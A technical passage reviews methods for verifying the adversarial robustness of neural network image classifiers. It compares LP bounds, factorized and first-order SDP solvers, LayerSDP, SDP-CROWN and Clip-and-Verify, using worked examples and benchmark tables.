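A general method also has to deal with points close to such a minimum. There the gap between the limits is small, so θ changes slowly while x may quickly move to the wrong end of its range. Bunel and colleagues treat two cases, according to a review that NeurIPS (2020) published with their paper. Under a nondegeneracy assumption, plain projected gradient descent converges at a rate of 1/ε for a target accuracy ε. For the degenerate case, they first design a way to escape exact local minima and then a way to escape the region around them. The second procedure takes on the order of ε⁻³ gradient computations. At an accuracy of 0.01, 1/ε is 100 and ε⁻³ is a million, ignoring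 constant factors.

Spurious minima of this kind are probably less common in a wide network than in the example. A neuron in the first hidden layer reaches z = l or z = u only when every pixel with a nonzero weight is at one particular end of its range, and the worst input for the whole network usually trades off the effects of many neurons.

The theorems also assume that the limits are smooth, but max{0, z} has a corner at z = 0, so the theorems don't strictly cover the triangle LP. For the factorized SDP, NPCQ excludes this corner.

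### The lower bound

The value of the rewritten problem at any allowed x and θ is an upper bound on the LP minimum, so it doesn't prove robustness. But Bunel and colleagues' method also produces dual feasible solutions as it runs, and each gives a lower bound.

In the one-neuron example, the lead contains −y, so replacing y by its upper limit can only lower the result:

0.4 + 0.1x − y ≥ 0.4 + 0.1x − 0.2(x + 1.6) = 0.08 − 0.1x.

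The right-hand side is smallest at x = 0.4, where it equals 0.04. This bound holds even when the solver is stuck at x = −1.6. Because the solver's value of 0.24 differs from the bound, the solver may have stopped too early. In a deeper network, we make the same replacement layer by layer, from the last layer back to the input. We replace each neuron with its upper limit if its coefficient is negative and its lower limit if its coefficient is positive. Once only the inputs remain, we can choose the worst value for each pixel separately.

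A factorized SDP verifier needs the smallest eigenvalue of S and the radius R to compute its bound, while the LP bound needs only a backward pass and doesn't depend on LICQ.

The corner of the ReLU does complicate the bound, because the lower limit max{0, z} isn't linear. A verifier replaces it with a line αz below it, with α anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose the lead for the same neuron is 0.1 + y − 0.5x. The LP minimum is 0.1, at x = y = 0. With α = 0 the bound is −0.1 and with α = 1 it is −0.7, so neither proves robustness. With α = 0.5 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.1. The ReLU has slopes 0 and 1 on either side of its corner, so an ordinary gradient doesn't supply the right α, and the verifier has to search for it.

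### Speed, and how verifiers bound the LP now

Bunel and colleagues report that their method reached small duality gaps within a few gradient steps on neural network verification, and solved large problems faster than off-the-shelf and specialized solvers. DeepMind's verification library *jax_verify* includes the method alongside a version of the triangle LP that uses a standard solver.

These gains make a fixed relaxation faster to solve, whereas factorizing the SDP makes it practical to solve a relaxation that is often tighter. A faster LP solver would have saved Salman and colleagues much of their computation, but it would not have proved any more images robust.

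General LP solvers have also improved since 2020. Bunel and colleagues tried the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which alternates gradient steps in the LP's variables and multipliers, and found it uncompetitive. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes PDLP, a solver that adds practical enhancements to that method, and reports promising results for the versions of PDLP that run on graphics processors (GPUs). The 2020 timings therefore don't show which approach would be faster today.

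Branch and bound is harder to combine with the fractions. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) shows that fixing a ReLU in its off state amounts to setting its upper limit u to zero in the triangle LP. The LP then also requires z ≤ 0. That condition involves the whole previous layer, and no interval for a single fraction can enforce it, so the method would need an additional multiplier or penalty for every split.

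Verifiers in 2025 and 2026 mostly bound the LP through its dual instead of solving it exactly. For example, α,β-CROWN propagates linear bounds on a GPU and tightens them by gradient descent on many cases at once, as *B^3-PWL* (2026) describes. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses a similar dual for an LP with extra constraints that link several neurons. It optimizes the slopes α and a non-negative multiplier for each extra constraint, and every choice of these values gives a valid lower bound.

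## How does factorization compare with other ways to scale semidefinite verification?

Verifiers can bound the triangle LP through its dual, where any multipliers give a valid bound. The same approach works for an SDP, and Dathathri and colleagues used it in SDP-FO, a solver that never stores X or a factor of it. Other researchers split X into smaller matrices or add a semidefinite bound to fast linear methods. As in Chiu and Zhang's tests, how these methods compare with factorization depends largely on whether the attacker faces a Euclidean limit or a separate limit on each pixel.

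### Optimizing the multipliers directly

SDP-FO rescales every activation to lie between −1 and 1, and Dathathri and colleagues measure the wrong class's lead over the correct one, so a proof of robustness needs an upper bound below zero. Let v contain the constant 1 and the N rescaled activations. For any non-negative multipliers λ, every real run of the network satisfies

wrong class's lead ≤ c(λ) + ½vᵀM(λ)v,

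where the number c(λ) and the matrix M(λ) come from adding up the objective and the constraints, each weighted by its multiplier. Now choose a non-negative number κᵢ for each entry of v and put these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix K. Then

vᵀMv = vᵀKv − vᵀ(K − M)v.

No entry of v is larger than 1 in size, so vᵀKv is at most Σκᵢ and the squared length of v is at most N + 1. Let −γ be the smallest eigenvalue of K − M, or let γ be 0 if none is negative. It follows that

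wrong class's lead ≤ c(λ) + ½(Σκᵢ + (N + 1)γ).

This argument doesn't depend on how the solver found λ and κ, so every step gives a valid bound as long as the solver doesn't underestimate γ.

In each step, SDP-FO uses the Lanczos algorithm to estimate the eigenvector with eigenvalue −γ. Holding it fixed, SDP-FO differentiates the bound with respect to λ and κ, takes a gradient step and sets any negative entries to zero. Products with K − M, like products with S, take only a few passes through the network, and memory grows only linearly with N. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that an interior-point solver would need about 10 petabytes of memory for 10,000 activations.

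Chiu and Zhang's bound for the factorized problem is also valid for any multipliers, but their solver, Knitro, searches for a factor and multipliers that together satisfy the first-order conditions, and is not designed to improve the bound at every step. Until it finds them, the eigenvalue penalty may be too large for the bound to be useful. SDP-FO minimizes the proven bound directly, so it can stop as soon as the bound drops below zero.

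However, SDP-FO has to minimize a nonsmooth function. The smallest eigenvalue isn't smooth where it is repeated, and this happens at the optimum whenever the SDP's solution has rank above one, because S then has several zero eigenvalues. Using one eigenvector at a time gives poor search directions there. The factorized problem stays smooth, which is consistent with the tiny duality gaps in Chiu and Zhang's tests.

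Dathathri and colleagues tested SDP-FO on networks not trained for verification. The table gives results for 500 test images with a separate limit on each pixel.

| Network | Limit per pixel | PGD upper bound | SDP-FO | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv, MNIST | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CNN-A-Mix, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CNN-B-Adv, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

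The CNN-A networks have about 10,000 activations and CNN-B has about 20,000, far more than any network in Chiu and Zhang's main tests. SDP-FO took up to three hours per instance on a GPU. Memory no longer limited it at these sizes, but its bounds became looser as the networks grew. The gap was wider on CNN-B than on CNN-A, and Dathathri and colleagues saw it grow further on larger networks.

SDP-FO proved 91% of the images robust on Raghunathan and colleagues' PGD-trained network, up from the 82% they had reported with an interior-point solver. The improvement came from the preactivation bounds, which Dathathri and colleagues computed with CROWN instead of the earlier work's interval arithmetic. CROWN passes linear bounds through the layers. On identical instances, SDP-FO's bounds were slightly worse than the interior-point solver's.

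### Smaller matrices and tighter constraints

Because each constraint involves at most two neighbouring layers, many entries of X appear in no constraint. LayerSDP (Batten et al., 2021) leaves those entries out by using one matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers and requiring consecutive matrices to agree on the layer they share. This gives the same minimum as one large matrix, according to *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, 2023). LayerSDP also adds the triangle's sloping edge for every ReLU, which can only raise the minimum.

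The saving from splitting the matrix depends on the shape of the network. For an MNIST classifier with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, a single large matrix has 1,585 rows. The largest of the smaller matrices still has 885, because it contains all 784 pixels. The smaller matrices also need extra constraints so that they agree on the layers they share. For a layer of 100 neurons, this takes about 5,150 equations when written out entry by entry. Lan and colleagues give the time per interior-point step as O(n³m + n²m² + m³) for n rows and m equations, so these constraints can offset part of the saving. A factorized solver gains less from the split, since it never computes the entries that LayerSDP leaves out.

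Lan and colleagues then tighten LayerSDP with a constraint based on eigenvectors. In the factorized form, each ReLU equation is u(u − z) + ⟨v, v − s⟩ = 0, where u and z are values and v and s are spreads. The linear constraints make u(u − z) non-negative, so the relaxed attacker gains something only when ⟨v, v − s⟩ is negative. That term is a quadratic form in the spreads of the neuron and its inputs. If w holds the incoming weights, the form has exactly one negative eigenvalue (for nonzero w),

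(1 − √(1 + ‖w‖²))/2.

The attacker therefore needs some spread along the corresponding eigenvector q. Let t be the component of the values along q, and suppose the verifier has proved that t lies between l and h. The new constraint is

squared spread along q ≤ (t − l)(h − t).

A real run has no spread, so it always satisfies the constraint. For the one-neuron example with centre −0.6, the basic SDP's solution has a squared spread of about 0.380 along q. The constraint allows only about 0.274 there (an original calculation), so it excludes that solution.

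Branch and bound tightens the limit further. Lan and colleagues split the interval from l to h at its midpoint and solve a new SDP for each half. The constraint allows a squared spread of at most (h − l)²/4, so each split reduces this maximum by a factor of four. With enough splits, the bound can in principle reach the true margin.

They tested the method on the first 100 MNIST images, with a separate limit on each pixel. The table gives the share of images proved robust and the average time per image. β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound part of α,β-CROWN, ran on a GPU, while the SDP methods used MOSEK on a 32-core processor.

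| Network | PGD upper bound | Eigenvector constraints and splits | LayerSDP | One large SDP | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues' PGD-trained network | 94% | 92% (2,161 s) | 91% (2,036 s) | 82% (12,079 s) | 88% (8 s) |
| Five hidden layers of 100 | 91% | 80% (1,379 s) | 75% (1,034 s) | 52% (6,760 s) | 78% (238 s) |
| Eight hidden layers of 100 | 86% | 47% (625 s) | 35% (446 s) | 22% (2,148 s) | 69% (461 s) |
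| Five hidden layers of 200 | 96% | 93% (3,875 s) | 92% (3,180 s) | 76% (25,850 s) | 84% (190 s) |

LayerSDP accounts for most of the improvement over the large SDP. The new constraints and splits verify 12 more images on the deepest network, but only one more on each of two others. At eight hidden layers, β-CROWN does much better than every SDP method. BM similarly lost its advantage on Chiu and Zhang's deeper networks.

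SDP-FO proved none of the images robust on the two networks with hidden layers of 100, according to results that Lan and colleagues take from Batten and colleagues. The large SDP proved 52% and 22% robust on the same networks, so the relaxation can't explain the failure. Ueda and colleagues expected the missing interior to hurt gradient-only methods most. This result is consistent with that, but poorly chosen step sizes could also have caused it.

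Both kinds of constraint would also fit into a factorized verifier. The sloping edge is a linear inequality in the values. The eigenvector constraint has the same form as the ball that BM-Full places around each hidden neuron, with its centre at (l + h)/2 and radius (h − l)/2. Including both would add two constraints per ReLU, but Chiu and Zhang's proof that the multipliers are unique doesn't cover them.

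### A semidefinite bound inside linear bound propagation

Chiu and Zhang also helped develop a method that gives up part of the SDP's tightness for speed. As linear bound propagation works backwards through the network, it has a weight vector c for the ReLU outputs at each layer and looks for slopes g and an offset h such that

cᵀReLU(z) ≥ gᵀz + h

for every preactivation vector z that the layer can receive. α-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that optimizes the slopes, chooses h so that the inequality holds for all z in a box. If z actually ranges over a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions, the corners of the enclosing box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN, the method of Chiu and colleagues, computes the offset for the ball instead.

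They derive the offset from the dual of an SDP, but a shorter argument gives the same formula. Let ẑ be the centre of the ball and take any λ > 0. Inside the ball, (λ/2)(‖z − ẑ‖² − ρ²) is never positive, so adding it to cᵀReLU(z) − gᵀz can only lower the result. The sum then separates into one piece per neuron. Write zᵢ = p if neuron i is on and zᵢ = −p if it is off, with p ≥ 0. Apart from constants, the piece is

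- (λ/2)p² + (cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ)p if the neuron is on,
- (λ/2)p² + (gᵢ + λẑᵢ)p if it is off.

The minimum of (λ/2)p² + ap over p ≥ 0 is −min{a, 0}²/(2λ). Taking the worse of the two states gives −φᵢ²/(2λ), where

φᵢ = min{cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0}.

Adding the constants back gives the offset

h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ].

Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can optimize λ along with the slopes and stop at any time. The method needs only one λ per layer.

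When the ball is centred at zero, the best λ gives h = −ρ‖φ‖, where ‖φ‖ is the Euclidean length. The box gives −ρΣ|φᵢ|, which can be up to √n times as large in magnitude. Suppose two neurons have c = (−1, −1) and the ball has radius 1. With g = (−½, −½), both entries of φ are −½, so the offset is −1 for the box and about −0.707 for the ball. Minimizing gᵀz + h over the ball then gives about −1.707 with the box's offset and about −1.414 with the ball's, which matches the true minimum of −√2.

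In a deeper network, the method has to enclose each layer's preactivations in a new ball, and these enclosures can become loose. Chiu and colleagues tested networks they had retrained to have a small Lipschitz constant, which keeps the balls small by limiting how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. The table gives results for 200 images under a Euclidean limit and the average time per image.

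| Network | Radius | PGD upper bound | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 36% (302 s) | 29% |
| ConvLarge, MNIST | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% (66 s) | 0% (307 s) | 77% |
| CNN-B, CIFAR-10 | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 0% (8.7 s) | 3% (193 s) | 33% |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 2.5% (47 s) | 5% (289 s) | 47.5% |

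The CIFAR-10 version of ConvLarge has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. The last column shows results for a bound computed by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, which takes about a second. This bound does far better than β-CROWN on the convolutional networks in the table, so part of SDP-CROWN's success comes from how Chiu and colleagues trained those networks. On MNIST ConvLarge, SDP-CROWN improves on this bound by only 2.5 percentage points.

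Chiu and colleagues ran BM-Full only on the MNIST MLP because they considered it too slow for the other networks. BM-Full proved 53% of the images robust, compared with 32.5% for SDP-CROWN, but took 0.3 hours per image instead of 2.5 seconds, roughly 430 times as long. SDP-CROWN therefore verified about 40% fewer images than BM-Full, which doesn't support Chiu and colleagues' description of its tightness as approaching that of computationally demanding SDP methods.

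An LP verifier that computes the same preactivation bounds as BM-Full took 75 seconds per image. BM-Full took a quarter of an hour longer, and the factorized solve probably took most of that extra time.

### Keeping the shape of the ball

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of SDP-CROWN. First, a weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in another whose axes line up with the neurons. If the tilted ellipsoid is narrow in some direction, the enclosure can be much wider. Second, SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from α-CROWN's formulas, which suit a box. The new method optimizes the slopes freely and requires z to be the image of a point in the previous layer's ellipsoid.

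Keeping the exact image introduces a matrix A = DWᵀΛWD, where W is the weight matrix, D contains the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes and Λ contains multipliers. The bound needs a number σ at least as large as every eigenvalue of A. Finding the smallest such σ would be expensive, so the method uses a row sum. For any positive scales lᵢ, no eigenvalue of A exceeds the largest value of

Aᵢᵢ + Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ|lⱼ/lᵢ, with the sum over all j other than i.

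The verifier can also optimize the scales, and any choice of scales is safe. In a convolutional layer, two inputs interact only if the same filter position covers both, so most entries of A are zero and a GPU can compute the sums quickly.

On the Lipschitz-regularized networks, the experiments used balls without the exact image because the balls were already nearly tight. Better slopes alone raised the share of images proved robust on the MNIST MLP from 32.5% to 44%, and branch and bound raised it to 49.5% in 8.4 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, the method proved 66.5% of images robust, or 70.5% with branch and bound. The PGD upper bound was 72.5%.

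The exact image matters more on networks without Lipschitz regularization. The table shows three such networks. The strongest baseline that doesn't use SDP bounds is BICCOS, which adds cutting planes to branch and bound.

| Network | Radius | PGD upper bound | Affine-image method | With branch and bound | SDP-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-small ADV, MNIST | 0.25 | 98.5% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 33% | 3.5% |
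| CNN-small NOR, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 34.5% | 25% |
| CNN-A-Adv, CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 63.5% | 39.5% | 49% | 9% | 13.5% |

SDP-CROWN is the only semidefinite baseline in these experiments. Without BM-Full or SDP-FO, they don't show how close the new bounds come to the minimum of a full SDP. BM-Full's 53% from the 2025 paper can't be compared with 49.5% until someone runs both methods on the same problem. For what should be the same MLP, radius and 200 images, the 2026 paper gives a PGD upper bound of 50.5%. If both papers had tested the same problem, PGD would have broken at least five images that BM-Full had proved robust. Possibly, one experiment kept pixel values between 0 and 1 and the other didn't.

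### Current verifiers under per-pixel limits

When each pixel's change is limited separately, methods that combine fast linear bounds with branch and bound have continued to improve. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) makes better use of the constraints that each split creates. Fixing a ReLU as on or off implies a linear inequality on the input. The less compute-intensive of the paper's procedures uses that inequality to shrink the box of allowed inputs, then recomputes the limits on hidden neurons over the smaller box.

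The more thorough procedure tightens a hidden neuron's limit directly. With one extra inequality, the dual has a single multiplier and is piecewise linear, so sorting its breakpoints gives the exact optimum. With several inequalities, the procedure updates one multiplier at a time. On one control benchmark, this reduced the number of subproblems by 96%.

Zhou and colleagues tested Clip-and-Verify on the networks from the SDP-FO paper, but they didn't run SDP-FO or any other semidefinite solver. On CNN-B-Adv, with the same limit of 2/255 per pixel, Clip-and-Verify proved 51.5% of the images robust, and the successful proofs took 7.7 seconds on average. Dathathri and colleagues reported 32.8% for SDP-FO, with up to three hours per instance. The papers used different image samples, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the PGD upper bounds were 65% and 64%, which suggests the choice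 of images explains little of the difference. The MNIST results can't be compared even roughly, because Clip-and-Verify used a limit of 0.3 and SDP-FO used 0.1.

Clip-and-Verify is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the latest verification competition, with Vibecheck second and PyRAT third (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The α,β-CROWN team lists linear bounds, branch and bound, cutting planes and, for smaller networks, mixed-integer programming, but no semidefinite component.

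The ranking compares complete tools on many kinds of problem and doesn't measure how well a relaxation handles a Euclidean limit. The rules also make it hard for a slow solver to compete, because the time limits for all instances in one benchmark can total at most six hours. At the 0.3 hours per image that BM-Full needed on the MNIST MLP, six hours would be enough for 20 images. A newly expanded specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, supports nonlinear operations, so future competitions could include Euclidean limits more easily.

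### General low-rank solvers on GPUs

Replacing Knitro with newer software for low-rank SDPs, such as HALLaR or its GPU version, cuHALLaR, might make factorized verification faster without changing the relaxation. According to *A User Manual for cuHALLaR* (2025), both minimize ⟨C, X⟩ over positive semidefinite matrices that satisfy linear equations and have trace at most τ. They use an augmented Lagrangian, as Burer and Monteiro did, and combine low-rank updates with the Frank-Wolfe method.

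The Frank-Wolfe step serves a similar purpose to rank lifting. A linear objective over positive semidefinite matrices with trace at most τ reaches its minimum at τqqᵀ, where q is the eigenvector for the objective's most negative eigenvalue. Moving towards that matrix adds one column to the factor. The augmented Lagrangian penalizes constraint violations, so this step doesn't need LICQ to repair them.

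A verification SDP nearly has the required form, with τ in the role of R². Its inequalities would have to become equations, which we can achieve by adding a row to U for each inequality and setting the row's squared length equal to the slack. No constraint restricts the new row's inner products with other rows, so it needs no extra column. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the 401 inequalities would increase the number of rows from 985 to 1,386. The trace limit would also have to cover the slacks, which would increase the penalty for a negative eigenvalue.

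LoRADS is another candidate and also has a GPU version. *cuHALLaR* (2025) compares the two GPU solvers and describes a two-stage method that uses Burer and Monteiro's algorithm to warm-start the second stage. No published work appears to have run HALLaR, cuHALLaR or LoRADS on neural network verification. Their speed on large SDPs might not carry over directly, since verifying 1,000 digits means solving up to 9,000 moderately sized SDPs instead of one very large one. A useful test would solve many of these in parallel and use weak duality to check the returned multipliers.

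### The methods side by side

The table lists the quantities each method optimizes and whether the method gives a valid bound before it converges. The network sizes come from experiments with different training methods, radii and images, so they can't be used to compare the methods' performance.

| Method | Variables | Valid bound before convergence? | Input limit it suits | Largest network tested (not comparable) |
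|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM-Full | r per input and neuron | Yes, after an eigenvalue check, but often too loose to use | Euclidean | Nine hidden layers |
| SDP-FO | A few multipliers per activation | Yes, with an accurate eigenvalue | Per pixel in its robustness tests; allows any quadratic limit | About 20,000 activations |
| LayerSDP, with or without eigenvector constraints | One matrix per pair of layers | Only after checking the multipliers | Per pixel | 1,000 hidden neurons |
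| SDP-CROWN | Slopes and one λ per layer | Yes | Euclidean | About 65,000 neurons |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN | Slopes, multipliers and scales | Yes | Euclidean | About 65,000 neurons |
| Clip-and-Verify | Slopes and multipliers for splits | Yes | Per pixel | TinyImageNet classifiers |
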